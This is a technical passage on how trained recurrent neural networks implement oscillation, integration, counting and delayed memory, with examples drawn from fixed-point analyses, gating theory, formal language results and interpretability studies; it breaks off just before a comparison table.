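In the second task, a constant input $x$ between 0 and 1 sets a frequency $\omega = 0.04x + 0.01$, and the network has to output $\sin(2\pi\omega t)$ for 500 steps. If $t$ counts steps, one cycle takes 100 steps at the lowest frequency and 20 at the highest.

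In every design that learned the task, the state moved around a roughly circular loop. Each frequency had its own loop, and the loops were stacked along a third dimension. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues held the input constant, they found a single fixed point in the middle of the corresponding loop. The linearised dynamics there had one pair of complex eigenvalues with magnitude slightly above 1, and their angle matched the required frequency well.

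For the highest frequency, the state has to turn by 18° per step. Eigenvalues of $1.01(\cos 18° \pm i \sin 18°)$ would produce this rotation. A small deviation from the fixed point would then make a full turn in 20 steps and grow by 22% over those steps. The growth stops at the distance where the nonlinearity balances it, which sets the size of the loop.

The frequency predicted by the eigenvalues differed slightly from the required one, by an amount that depended on the network's design and activation function. So all the networks relied on an unstable rotation, but the nonlinearity corrected its speed by different amounts.

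The map of fixed-point topology showed no clusters on this task. That is weak evidence, because with only one fixed point per input there is little topology to compare. The eigenvalues are stronger evidence, because the task doesn't require an unstable fixed point whose eigenvalues have the right angle. Training must also have created the limit cycles. According to Can and Krishnamurthy, large networks with random weights and no changing input settle at a fixed point or become chaotic, and limit cycles require finely tuned weights.

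Maheswaranathan and colleagues excluded LSTMs with ReLU, which didn't train effectively on this task. That removed 360 networks, one of the eight combinations of design and activation function. The oscillation result for LSTMs therefore comes only from networks with tanh.

### Adding up one stream and ignoring another

The third task combines memory with selection. For 30 steps, the network receives two streams of noise, each with its own average between −1 and 1. A constant context input indicates which stream the network should add up. Valerio Mante, David Sussillo and colleagues trained vanilla networks on a similar task in 2013 to model recordings from the prefrontal cortex.

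With the context input held constant and both streams at zero, all the designs had an approximate line attractor for each context. As in the sentiment networks, the position along the line stores the total. But while "delicious" always counts as positive, the same input here has to count toward the total in one context and have no lasting effect in the other.

Left eigenvectors make this possible. Suppose stream A moves the first of two units and stream B moves the second, and the Jacobian depends on the context:

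$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A pulse on stream A sets the state to (1, 0). In context A, the state then moves to (1, 1) and stays there. In context B, it moves to (0, 0), and the pulse is lost. A pulse on stream B is lost in context A and kept in context B. Both matrices store the total along the right eigenvector (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1. Only the left eigenvector changes, from (1, 0) in context A to (0, 1) in context B. In a trained network, the context input can change the Jacobian by moving the state to a region where the units have different slopes.

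Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that the vanilla networks integrated the chosen stream through a single mode with eigenvalue 1, as the 2013 networks had. The gated networks had many more eigenvalues near 1 and spread the input over those modes. To count how many modes were needed, the researchers gave the linearised system a pulse of size 1 and set its eigenvalues to zero one at a time, starting with the smallest. The mode with the largest eigenvalue was enough in the vanilla networks, while the gated networks needed more.

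They called this "essentially the same integration strategy" with a different number of modes. Whether that is fair depends on what the number means. Take two units that each nearly copy their own value,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.999 \end{pmatrix}$$

with an input that sets the state to (1, 1) and a readout that averages the two units. Each mode carries half of the pulse, so removing the smaller one halves the output. But if 0.999 were exactly 1, the direction (1, 1) would itself be an eigenvector, and a single mode could carry the whole pulse. Over 30 steps the two cases barely differ, since the output ends at 0.985 in one and 1 in the other. A count of several modes therefore doesn't show that a network keeps several totals. The state can still move along one line.

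The extra slow modes do affect what else the network retains. In the example, a disturbance that sets the state to (1, −1) is still almost intact after 30 steps, though it barely changes the readout. In a network with one slow mode and fast decay everywhere else, the same disturbance would soon disappear, except for any part in the slow mode. A vanilla network therefore retains almost nothing except the total, while a gated network may retain much more and rely on the readout to filter it out. Both kinds of network have a line of fixed points, but their linearised dynamics around it differ.

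The trials were also short. An eigenvalue of 0.99 keeps 74% of an input after 30 steps and 0.999 keeps 97%, so eigenvalues very close to 1 help a network less on this task than on the sentiment task.

Even the topology differed somewhat across networks on this task. The fixed points along the line attractors clustered by activation function, but not strongly by design. This is possibly because a tanh unit's output flattens at both ends of its range while a ReLU unit's has no upper limit, so the lines may bend or end in different places, though the study didn't test this.

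### Untrained networks that resembled trained ones

The SVCCA results differed from the fixed-point results. On all three tasks, the maps separated networks by architecture and activation function, and CKA produced similar clusters. From geometry alone, each kind of network would seem to have its own solution.

To find out how much the scores depended on solving the task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues fed the integration task's inputs to trained and untrained vanilla networks. In one example, the states of a trained tanh network correlated more strongly with those of two untrained networks, one tanh and one ReLU, than with those of a trained ReLU network. Across many networks, trained ReLU networks were on average closer to untrained ReLU networks than to tanh networks.

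An untrained network can't do the task, so the closeness can't come from a shared way of doing it. The shared inputs account for part of it, and the activation function also has an effect, since ReLU units can never be negative and tanh units always stay between −1 and 1. Clusters on the SVCCA maps may largely reflect these constraints. If so, the scores are poor evidence of whether two networks share a mechanism. This matters for neuroscientists, who often use such scores to judge which artificial network best resembles a brain area.

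The control covered only the geometry of vanilla networks. As in the sentiment study, some of the gated networks' slow modes may have existed before training.

### Why gates produce slow modes

Can and Krishnamurthy, working with David Schwab, derived the Jacobian of a GRU. At a fixed point it reduces to the many-unit form of the earlier slope $g + (1-g)\mu$:

$$J = \operatorname{diag}(g) + \big(I - \operatorname{diag}(g)\big)\,M$$

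where $\operatorname{diag}(g)$ is a matrix with the update gates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $M$ is the Jacobian of the candidate. A further term, for the effect of the state on the gate itself, vanishes at a fixed point because the old state and the candidate are equal there.

For two units whose gates are 1 and 0, this gives

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ a & b \end{pmatrix}$$

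and the eigenvalues are 1 and $b$, whatever the weights behind $a$ and $b$.

Can and Krishnamurthy also worked out how strong the effect is in large networks with random weights. When a GRU's state is zero and all its update gates equal $g$, its eigenvalues fill a disc in the complex plane centred at $g$. The radius is $(1-g)$ times the reset gate times the scale of the recurrent weights. If the reset gate is 0.5 and the scale is 1, then with $g = 0.5$ the eigenvalues' magnitudes lie between 0.25 and 0.75, and no mode lasts longer than about 3.5 steps. With $g = 0.9$, they lie between 0.85 and 0.95, and the slowest mode lasts almost 20 steps. In a vanilla network, the disc is centred at 0, so few eigenvalues are close to 1.

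A gate can take a different value for each unit. As the weights into the gates get larger, each gate behaves more like a switch, either keeping the old value or replacing it. In the limit, the number of eigenvalues at exactly 1 equals the number of gates set to keep, which is half of the gates if they have no bias. A GRU with 256 units would then have 128 eigenvalues at 1 before training. An LSTM of the same size would also have 128, but out of 512, because its state contains two numbers per unit. The gated networks in the 2,880-network study also had a constant added to their update or forget gates. Researchers usually add such a constant to make a network keep more of its old state early in training, which would further increase the number of slow modes.

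Switch-like gates also make unstable fixed points less unstable. Can and Krishnamurthy showed that if a fixed point is not too unstable to begin with, the amount by which its largest eigenvalue exceeds 1 in magnitude shrinks exponentially as the gate weights grow. *Emergence of robust memory manifolds* (2021) analyzes a related network in continuous time. Without gates, a random network has no stable fixed points once the strength of its connections exceeds 1. With gates that are either fully open or fully closed, it settles at one of many marginally stable fixed points for any strength from 1 to about 3.27. Krishnamurthy and colleagues checked that the slow modes are not just a product of the linear approximation, and found that many directions in the full nonlinear dynamics also have average rates of growth or decay close to zero.

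This theory could explain the mode counts in the integration task. A vanilla network has to learn weights that bring one eigenvalue to 1, whereas a gated network starts with slow modes, so training mainly has to direct the right inputs into them and align the readout. The explanation fits the results, but neither the theory nor the 2,880-network study establishes it, because the theory describes random weights and the study didn't count slow modes before training. In preliminary experiments by Can and Krishnamurthy, GRUs whose gates were more switch-like at the start of training learned a task with long-range dependencies faster and more accurately, which suggests that the extra slow modes helped, at least in that task.

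### One network, fifteen tasks

Each of the 2,880 networks per task learned only that task. If a mechanism belongs to a kind of computation rather than to a particular task, a network that learns several related tasks might reuse it. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) tested this with networks that learned 15 tasks together. In the paper, a "dynamical motif" is a pattern of dynamics around a set of fixed points that performs a particular computation, such as an attractor that stores a direction.

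The tasks involved responding to a stimulus on a circle. In MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, holds it through a delay and then responds in that direction. MemoryAnti is the same, except that the response must be in the opposite direction. A rule input indicates the current task, and a fixation input switches off when the network should respond. Most of the networks were leaky vanilla networks, which keep 80% of the old state at each step and add 20% new content, like a UGRNN with its gate fixed at 0.8.

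In a network trained on MemoryPro alone, the state began at a fixed point in the centre of a ring. The stimulus pushed it outwards in the corresponding direction, and during the delay it settled at a position on the ring that stored the stimulus direction. This position did not affect the output until the fixation input switched off. The ring then rotated into directions that did affect the output, and the network responded.

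Driscoll and colleagues tested whether two sets of fixed points were the same structure by changing the input from one condition to the other in 20 steps and tracking the fixed points. They counted a motif as shared if its fixed points moved smoothly without appearing, disappearing or changing stability. By this test, MemoryPro and MemoryAnti shared a ring. During the stimulus, the network's state moved away from an unstable fixed point between two stable ones. The rule input shifted the unstable point, so the state went to a different stable point in each task and from there to the appropriate part of the shared ring.

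Tasks that required only a category instead shared a pair of point attractors. Other tasks had little in common. The relevant fixed point jumped between DelayAnti, which calls for a delayed response away from the stimulus, and ReactPro, which calls for an immediate response towards it. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that a jump is weaker evidence than a smooth path, because a different route between the two inputs might have connected the fixed points. A shortage of units doesn't explain the sharing, since networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, also shared motifs.

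They then varied the network in 48 ways, with three networks for each. The variants were leaky vanilla networks or leaky GRUs, with no LSTMs, and differed in size, starting weights and activation function. The activation function was tanh, tanh with negative values set to zero, or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. For each network, they measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each period of each task, then identified which periods involved similar sets of units. This pattern of similarity between periods agreed better among trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, so it came from learning rather than from the inputs or the design.

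This is good evidence that different networks divide the tasks in the same way, though it is less direct than a comparison of fixed points. The activation function still affected how the motifs were distributed across units. When unit activations could only be positive, separate groups of units handled separate motifs. Tanh networks had the same groupings of task periods, but these were spread across the units, so examining one unit at a time would miss them.

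Networks could also select their inputs in more than one way. In some networks, a stimulus relevant to the current task had a larger immediate effect on the state than an irrelevant one. In the two-unit example above, however, both streams enter with equal strength and the recurrent dynamics discard one of them. Two networks could therefore store a value using the same attractors and still select their inputs differently.

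Driscoll and colleagues tested the motifs causally by silencing groups of units. When they silenced the group active during delayed responses, the ring no longer rotated properly towards the readout, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. They also trained networks on just DelayAnti and MemoryPro, then taught them MemoryAnti by adjusting only the weights from its new rule input. These networks learned about as quickly and as well as networks that had first learned all 14 other tasks. Networks whose earlier tasks included no "anti" response learned slowly and unreliably. These results are hard to explain if each task has its own mechanism.

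*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* has since used networks trained on these tasks to test methods that try to recover a network's dynamics from its activity, partly because the inputs stay constant within each period, which suits fixed-point analysis. In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026), another leaky network also held the MemoryPro stimulus on a ring while the fixation input was on. When the fixation input was off, its trajectories collapsed towards a single fixed point, whereas Driscoll and colleagues found that a ring remained. The two networks seem to store the direction in the same way but produce the response differently.

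*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) adds a reason to disturb a network as well as record it. The paper constructs two linear networks with the same trajectory and the same eigenvalues but different connections. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

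behave this way. From a start at (1, 0), both produce (0.9, 0), (0.81, 0) and so on. But a push to the second unit reaches the first unit only in the second network. When the same analysis tracked the effects of small disturbances in a 256-unit network trained on the 15 tasks, those effects stayed fairly local in tasks with immediate responses. In memory tasks, they spread along pathways that lasted through the delay.

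## Counting and readable single units

Storing bits, producing sine waves and adding up noise for 30 steps need only a limited range of values, so a network can do them with state entries that stay between −1 and 1. But a count can keep growing for as long as the input continues. Counting is therefore the clearest case in which the update rule, and not only training, determines which mechanism a network can learn.

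Researchers usually study counting with the language $a^n b^n$, whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network reads a string one letter at a time and has to accept "aaabbb" and reject "aaabb".

### Equal steps and shrinking steps

Suppose an LSTM's forget and input gates both stay at 1, and its candidate value is +1 for an "a" and −1 for a "b". The cell state then changes by exactly 1 at each letter and returns to 0 after a balanced string.

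A GRU unit cannot do this, because its new state is a weighted average of the old state and the candidate, which always stays between −1 and 1. The table compares the LSTM cell with a GRU unit that receives the same candidates and whose update gate stays at 0.9.

| Letter | LSTM cell | GRU unit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.100 |
| a | 2 | 0.190 |
| a | 3 | 0.271 |
| b | 2 | 0.144 |
| b | 1 | 0.030 |
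| b | 0 | −0.073 |

The GRU unit's upward steps shrink as it approaches 1, and its downward steps from there are larger, so it overshoots zero. After $n$ a's and $n$ b's, its value is $-(1-0.9^n)^2$, which is −0.07 for $n=3$ and −0.42 for $n=10$. Because this value varies with $n$, the readout can't just compare the unit with one fixed value. Large counts are also hard to distinguish, because the 31st "a" moves the unit by 0.004 and the 101st by about 0.000003.

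A vanilla tanh unit counts somewhat better if it stays near zero, where tanh is almost straight. One such unit follows $h_t = \tanh(h_{t-1} \pm s)$, with plus for "a" and minus for "b". With $s = 0.01$, twenty a's take it from 0 to 0.187 instead of 0.2, and it crosses zero after about 18 b's, two too early. With $s = 0.001$, the error after twenty of each is about 3% of a step, but the readout has to distinguish states that differ by 0.001. A GRU can behave like this unit by keeping its update gate near 0. A bounded network can therefore count over any range fixed in advance if its steps are small enough, but the count fails beyond that range. With $s = 0.01$, for example, the unit levels off at about 0.305 however many a's follow.

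A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so a vanilla network with ReLU can count as far as an LSTM. But a single unit that counts up for each a and down for each b can't reliably check that the two counts match, because it cannot go below zero and so ends at 0 for both "aaabbb" and "aaabbbbb". *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes using one unit to count the a's and another to count the b's, then comparing the two.

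Whether a gated network can keep an open-ended counter depends on how its gates are coupled and on its activation function, not on how many gates it has. As Weiss and colleagues point out, an LSTM loses its counter if its input and forget gates are tied to sum to one. A GRU with ReLU in its candidate would gain one, because it becomes a ReLU vanilla network when its update gate is 0 and its reset gate is 1. The usual contrast between LSTMs and GRUs therefore depends on tanh.

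Open-ended counting is also an idealisation. The common 32-bit floating-point format can represent every whole number only up to 16,777,216, after which adding 1 has no effect. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that vanilla networks with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The proof uses ReLU networks, and $a^n b^n$ isn't regular, so even they can't recognise it for every $n$ at finite precision. In practice, LSTMs and ReLU networks can still count in equal steps into the millions, while a tanh network has to fit every count between −1 and 1.

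These limits apply only to counts that keep growing. To track whether it has read an odd or even number of a's, a network needs two stable states and a rule for switching between them. The same approach works for counting modulo 3 or 12. Because the network cycles through a fixed set of states, the count can remain exact on inputs of any length. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) makes the converse point that an exact count requires a cycle, and cites work showing that linear recurrent networks whose eigenvalues are all positive can't count modulo any number.

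### Counters in trained networks

The equations show that an LSTM can count, but training might find another solution. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained LSTMs and GRUs with one layer of ten units on the languages $a^n b^n$, with $n$ up to 100, and $a^n b^n c^n$, with $n$ up to 50.

| Language | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | correct up to $n=256$, then accepts strings with one extra b instead | accepts one extra b above $n=38$ and two above 97; rejects balanced strings above 198 |
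| $a^n b^n c^n$ | correct up to $n=100$, then also accepts one extra b; rejects balanced strings above 120 | accepts a string of 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's; rejects balanced strings above 63 |

The LSTM counted correctly to at least twice the largest training length in both languages. The GRU made mistakes well within the training range, which is surprising because Weiss and colleagues trained their networks towards perfect accuracy on a separate set of strings. The mistakes may have arisen because they chose the numbers of a's and b's in the incorrect strings independently, so with lengths up to 100, only about one incorrect string in a hundred had exactly one b too many. The GRU could do well on such strings by tracking length only roughly. The LSTM learned to count precisely from the same examples, so the comparison still favours it, but a GRU trained on near misses might have made fewer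 errors at short lengths.

Their final test did use near misses. They drew a base length of up to 200 for the first language and up to 150 for the second, then shifted each letter's count by up to two. The LSTM scored 100% and 98.6%, and the GRU 87.0% and 86.9%. If all five shifts from −2 to 2 were equally likely, a classifier that rejected every string would have scored about 80% on the first language and 96% on the second, because that is the share of strings that were unbalanced. The GRU was only slightly better than that on the first language and clearly worse on the second.

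The recorded activity shows why the LSTM did better. Weiss and colleagues gave the LSTM a string of 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, far longer than it could classify, and its cell values still clearly showed counting. In the LSTM trained on $a^n b^n c^n$, two cells served as counters. In the GRU trained on $a^n b^n$, some units seemed to count within a limited range, but they became erratic at around step 1,750. The GRU trained on $a^n b^n c^n$ was even harder to interpret.

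The LSTM eventually fails because its gates never reach exactly 1, so the learned counter is only a good approximation of the ideal, exact one. In an example from Weiss and colleagues, a cell might rise by 0.99 for each "a" and fall by 0.98 for each "b", so a balanced string leaves 0.01 behind for each pair of letters. At $n = 100$ the remainder is 1, which one more "b" would almost cancel, so the network would reject the balanced string and accept the one with an extra "b". The trained LSTM made this kind of error above $n = 256$. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* accordingly classes LSTMs with other recurrent networks as reading a graded state that drifts with length.

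The lengths appear to come from one network per design and language, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. Weiss and colleagues also didn't train any vanilla networks. They describe ReLU networks as notoriously hard to train, so an ability that the equations allow may seldom appear in practice.

### The formal hierarchy and its assumption

Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020) proved the contrast for saturated networks in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*. To saturate a network, they multiply all its weights by a number $N$ and let $N$ grow without limit. Every gate is then either open or closed, and every tanh outputs −1, 0 or 1.

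One measure of a saturated network's memory is the number of different states it can reach on inputs of up to $n$ letters. A saturated GRU with ten units has at most $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ states, however long the input. A saturated vanilla network with tanh units also has a fixed limit. An LSTM cell can gain or lose 1 at each letter, so after $n$ letters it can hold any whole number from $-n$ to $n$, and $k$ cells can hold up to about $(2n+1)^k$ combinations. Storing one of these combinations takes a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. A network with a stack, a memory that lets it add items and remove the latest one, needs a number of bits proportional to $n$, according to *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021).

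An LSTM can also use its count while still reading. Merrill and colleagues built one that closes its input gate when the next letter is "b" and the count is zero. On "aabbb" its cell holds 1, 2, 1, 0 and 0 in turn, where a plain counter would end at −1. They proved that no weighted finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that sums numerical scores over paths, can compute this function. The quasi-recurrent network (QRNN), a faster relative of the LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few letters, therefore can't compute it either.

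This matters for the language of strings that begin with a balanced block and continue with anything, such as "aabbabba". Once the network has seen "aabb", it must remember that whatever comes next. An LSTM can detect that its counter has returned to zero and store the result in another cell. A single-layer QRNN keeps counting and can't preserve the result. Merrill and colleagues found two long strings, one in the language and one outside it, that always leave the QRNN in the same state.

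The theorem may not fully apply to ordinary trained networks, because saturation removes the intermediate gate values that let a GRU count over a limited range. The GRU unit in the earlier table, for example, used a gate of 0.9, which a saturated GRU cannot have. The theorem therefore excludes one kind of approximate counter by assumption. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this, and offer only as a hypothesis that the abilities networks learn in practice follow the same hierarchy.

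Merrill and colleagues trained only LSTMs and QRNNs, and their experiments support the hypothesis for both. In one task, a network had to accept strings in which the numbers of a's and b's differed by less than five. The theory implies that a one-layer QRNN with a linear readout can't recognise this language. But in the corrected results they published after finding an error, this QRNN reached 100% accuracy on strings of 64 letters, the training length. As the strings got longer, up to 2,048 letters, its accuracy dropped sooner than the other networks' did. They explained that a network with a fixed number of states can do well at the training length because the test strings rarely require a state it hasn't learned. The hierarchy predicts how networks extrapolate to longer strings better than it predicts how they perform at lengths they were trained on.

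### Number variables in GRUs and LSTMs

A GRU's inability to count without limit therefore doesn't show that it uses a different mechanism over a short range. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) tests this directly. The networks read 1 to 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger token, then had to produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens and stop. The Multi-Object version of the task had three kinds of demonstration token, the Single-Object version had one, and the Same-Object version used a single token for both demonstration and response. Grant and colleagues trained five networks of each design on each version and analysed those with over 99% accuracy.

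They compared two possible programs. One keeps a single count that goes up during the demonstration and down during the response, plus a "phase" variable that records which part is under way. The other keeps two counts, one for each part, and stops when they match. They tested each program with interchange interventions. The table shows how often swapping the single count had exactly the predicted effect.

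| Network and permitted map | Multi-Object | Single-Object | Same-Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, rotation | 0.946 | 0.908 | 0.370 |
| LSTM, rotation | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.958 |
| GRU, any invertible linear map | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
| LSTM, any invertible linear map | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

On the Multi-Object task, GRUs and LSTMs both have a single count that researchers can move from one run to another. A program with two counts predicted the results of only 42–54% of swaps made with rotations in either design. So the two designs share a mechanism at the level of causal variables for counts up to 20, although their equations would make them differ at counts of 20,000.

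The Same-Object result is harder to interpret, because a rotation can isolate two variables only if the network stores them at right angles. Suppose a two-unit network has the state $(q, 0)$ at count $q$ during the demonstration and $(q+3, 4)$ during the response. A base run with a count of 6 in the demonstration is at (6, 0), and a source run with a count of 2 in the response is at (5, 4). Replacing the base run's first number with the source run's gives (5, 0), which is a count of 5 instead of 2, and no rotation does better. A linear map that first subtracts three-quarters of the second number from the first recovers the correct count. A low score with rotations can therefore simply mean that the network stores the count and the phase at an oblique angle.

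In one Same-Object GRU, though, the difference looked more substantial. During the demonstration, its state moved along a line. At the trigger, it jumped to the start of a parallel line and then moved in the same direction again, at a speed that depended on the count. Grant and colleagues wrote a third program to describe this, in which the response always covers the same distance and a smaller count means larger steps. Each step would cover a quarter of the distance after four demonstration tokens and a tenth after ten. With rotations, this program reached only 58.1%, so it was not a full account either.

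Linear maps also gave 97–98% for the two counts of the alternative program, so the near-perfect linear results don't show which program the GRU follows. The single count is the difference between those two counts, so a flexible enough linear map can recover any of the three. GRUs and LSTMs trained on the Same-Object task therefore match if the comparison allows all linear maps, but differ if it allows only rotations.

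Small transformers solved the tasks differently. Swapping their supposed count succeeded in only 11–13% of cases. When Grant and colleagues replaced the whole state after the first layer at one position, Multi-Object transformers with rotary position codes continued unaffected in 96.4% of trials. These networks recompute the answer from the earlier tokens at every step. GRUs and LSTMs thus both store a count, even though the task does not require it.

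The GRU also shows a sign of its limits, since swaps in a GRU with 128 units failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. One would expect this if neighbouring large counts lie close together, but Grant and colleagues suggest the cause may be that networks see small numbers more often, since every count to 15 passes through 5. They held out the numbers 4, 9, 14 and 17 during training. These are all inside the training range, so the networks' accuracy on them tests interpolation but not counting past 20.

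This comparison did not include a vanilla network. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) examines how small tanh networks stop when instructed to, but leaves gated networks to future experiments. It remains open whether a vanilla network trained on the same matching task would store the same single count.

### Units with a readable meaning

In Weiss and colleagues' LSTM, the count was visible in individual cells. Some cells in language models are readable too. Andrej Karpathy, Justin Johnson and Li Fei-Fei (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. One cell was active inside quotation marks and inactive outside them. Another changed steadily from the start of a line to its end, which is a count over a limited range. Many other cells had no obvious meaning, and the study compared the cells' activity with the text but didn't intervene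 on the cells.

The sentiment unit that Alec Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 was in an LSTM variant with 4,096 units, trained to predict the next byte of Amazon reviews. A threshold on that unit alone classified IMDB reviews with about 92% accuracy, compared with about 93% for a classifier that used all the units. The sentiment classifiers with line attractors stored a similar quantity along a direction that could involve many units.

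As the two-unit networks compared earlier showed, a change of coordinates can spread a quantity from one unit over several without affecting the output. In a purely linear network, nothing in training would favor one arrangement over the other. Gates and tanh act on each entry separately, so the arrangement matters in recurrent networks that use them. An LSTM counter confined to one cell can use candidates of +1 and −1, where tanh is flat and small errors in its input barely change the step. If two cells share the count in proportions of 0.6 and 0.8, their candidates have to stay at ±0.6 and ±0.8, where tanh is steeper and the same errors change the step more. An LSTM therefore benefits from keeping a long count in one cell. The benefit is smaller for short counts because errors have less time to build up.

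Results on trained LSTMs fit this account, though they don't prove it. Weiss and colleagues' LSTMs counted to 100 and had clear counting cells. In one of Grant and colleagues' LSTMs, which had 20 units and counted only to 20, many units contributed to the count. So readable single units don't always appear, even within one architecture. The two groups used different tasks and training methods, so the length of the count may not explain the difference.

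McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for structure that survives such changes of coordinates. They trained ten GRU-based networks to reverse lists of letters, and all ten were fully accurate on new lists. To analyse a network, they fitted an equation that gives each letter and each position its own vector, combines each letter's vector with the vector for its position, and adds up the results. They then fed the equation's output to the network's decoder in place of the real encoding. Across the feed-forward, recurrent and transformer networks they studied, this changed behaviour little or not at all. The result suggests that separately trained networks can arrange information in the same way even if no unit in one corresponds to a unit in another.

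### Selective units that do little

A unit can follow a variable closely without being part of the mechanism that uses it. Take two units with the Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and a readout that uses only the first. The first unit stores a total, and the second copies it one step later. The two are almost perfectly correlated with the total, yet silencing the second never changes the output. The opposite problem occurs if ten units each hold the total and the readout averages them. Silencing any one of them lowers the output by only a tenth, although together they are the whole mechanism.

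In Grant and colleagues' 20-unit LSTM, two units followed the count closely. When the researchers copied the activity of both from one run into another, the network produced the correct tokens for the new count in only 39.9% of cases, and the errors showed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. In the same network, swapping a single direction found by the linear method succeeded 82.6% of the time. Part of this gap may arise because the unit swap left the old count in the cell. The researchers describe that swap as a change to the hidden state, whereas their directions for LSTMs cover both the hidden state and the cell.

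Single units matter in some language models. Yair Lakretz and colleagues (2019) studied how an English LSTM with 1,300 units matches a verb to a distant subject, as in "The boy near the cars greets". They silenced units one at a time and found two that were important for this long-distance agreement, one for singular subjects and one for plural subjects. Silencing either unit did the most harm when a noun of the other number came between the subject and the verb. Many more units contained information about number over short distances, so selectivity for number alone would not have identified these two.

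Lakretz and colleagues later replicated the finding in a second language, identifying a similarly small set of specialised units in an LSTM trained on Italian. The quote cell, the line-length cell and the sentiment unit also come from LSTMs or a close variant. To find out whether such units depend on the architecture, researchers would have to train GRUs and vanilla networks on the same text from many random starts, silence each unit in turn, and compare how many units account for most of the drop in performance.

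## Several ways to hold a value across a delay

A counter has to change its state at every letter. A network that only has to receive a number, wait and then output it could keep its state constant during the wait, and most of the trained networks described so far do store values in states that hardly change. But a value can also pass from unit to unit, travel around a loop, or be represented very weakly until just before the network has to output it.

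Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied a version of the task that is simple enough to solve on paper. It uses a linear network in continuous time:

$$\dot x = -x + Wx + b\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = c^{\top} x(t)$$

One unit of time is the time constant of an isolated unit. A pulse of size $z$ sets the state to $bz$, and the output has to equal $z$ at time $T$. At all other times, the output can be anything. The state at time $T$ is $e^{(-I+W)T}bz$, where the matrix exponential does for a whole network what $e^{-t}$ does for one decaying unit. The network therefore solves the task whenever

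$$c^{\top} e^{(-I+W)T}\, b = 1$$

A network with 50 units has 2,600 weights to satisfy this single equation, and for almost any $W$, rescaling $b$ is enough. The task therefore barely constrains the mechanism, so something else must determine which solution a network learns.

### One persistent mode

Suppose that $c$ has length 1, that $W = a\,cc^{\top}$, and that $b = kc$. The state then stays on the line along $c$ and decays at the rate $1-a$, so the condition becomes

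$$k\,e^{-(1-a)T} = 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k = e^{(1-a)T}$$

For a delay of $T=5$, a network with no recurrent connections ($a=0$) needs an input strength of about 148, because less than 1% of the pulse remains. With $a=0.9$ it needs only about 1.65, and as $a$ approaches 1, the required strength approaches 1.

A little recurrence therefore greatly reduces the input weight needed. The sum of the squared weights in $W$ and $b$ is $a^2 + k^2$, which is about 22,000 for $a=0$, 3.5 for $a=0.9$ and close to 2 when $a$ is close to 1. Qian and Pehlevan proved that this sum can't be below 2 for any stable network when the delay is longer than one time constant. If small weights are the only goal, the best solution for such delays is a single mode that hardly decays and is aligned with both the input and the readout. For shorter delays, some decay makes the weights smaller, and the best value of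 $a$ at $T=0.5$ is about 0.69.

Gradient descent leads towards the same arrangement if the weights start small. At first, each training step changes $b$ in proportion to $c$, $c$ in proportion to $b$, and $W$ in proportion to $cb^{\top}$, so all three soon line up along a common direction. If $b$ and $c$ start with equal lengths, the recurrent strength $w$ then grows as $T/2$ times the squared length of $b$.

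For delays longer than two time constants, though, this path passes $w=1$, beyond which the mode grows instead of decaying. With $T=5$, training ends at $w \approx 1.15$, and $b$ and $c$ each have length about 0.68. A pulse of size 1 first appears in the output as 0.46, grows to exactly 1 at time 5, and would reach about 2.2 by time 10. Qian and Pehlevan obtained the minimum-weight solution from gradient descent only by preventing $w$ from exceeding 1. So even in this simplest case, unrestricted training can produce a network whose output is correct at the trained delay but too large at longer ones.

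### Chains that amplify the signal late

A persistent mode stays active throughout the delay and long afterwards, which would waste energy in a brain. Qian and Pehlevan measured the total activity after a pulse of size 1 as the integral of the squared length of the state. For a single mode, this total is $k^2/(2(1-a))$, which has a minimum of about $2.7\,T$ and becomes infinite as $a$ approaches 1.

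A network can be more economical if it keeps the signal faint and amplifies it shortly before the readout. Two units are enough to show how:

$$\dot x_2 = -0.3\,x_2, \qquad \dot x_1 = -0.3\,x_1 + g\,x_2$$

The pulse enters unit 2 with strength $\beta$, and the output is the activity of unit 1, which is $g\beta\,t\,e^{-0.3t}$. This equals 1 at $t=5$ if $g\beta \approx 0.90$, so if the connection $g$ is ten times as strong, the signal in unit 2 can be a tenth as large.

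The table compares such chains with single modes at $T=5$. The last column gives the variance of the output at the readout time if independent noise of unit strength enters every unit throughout the delay.

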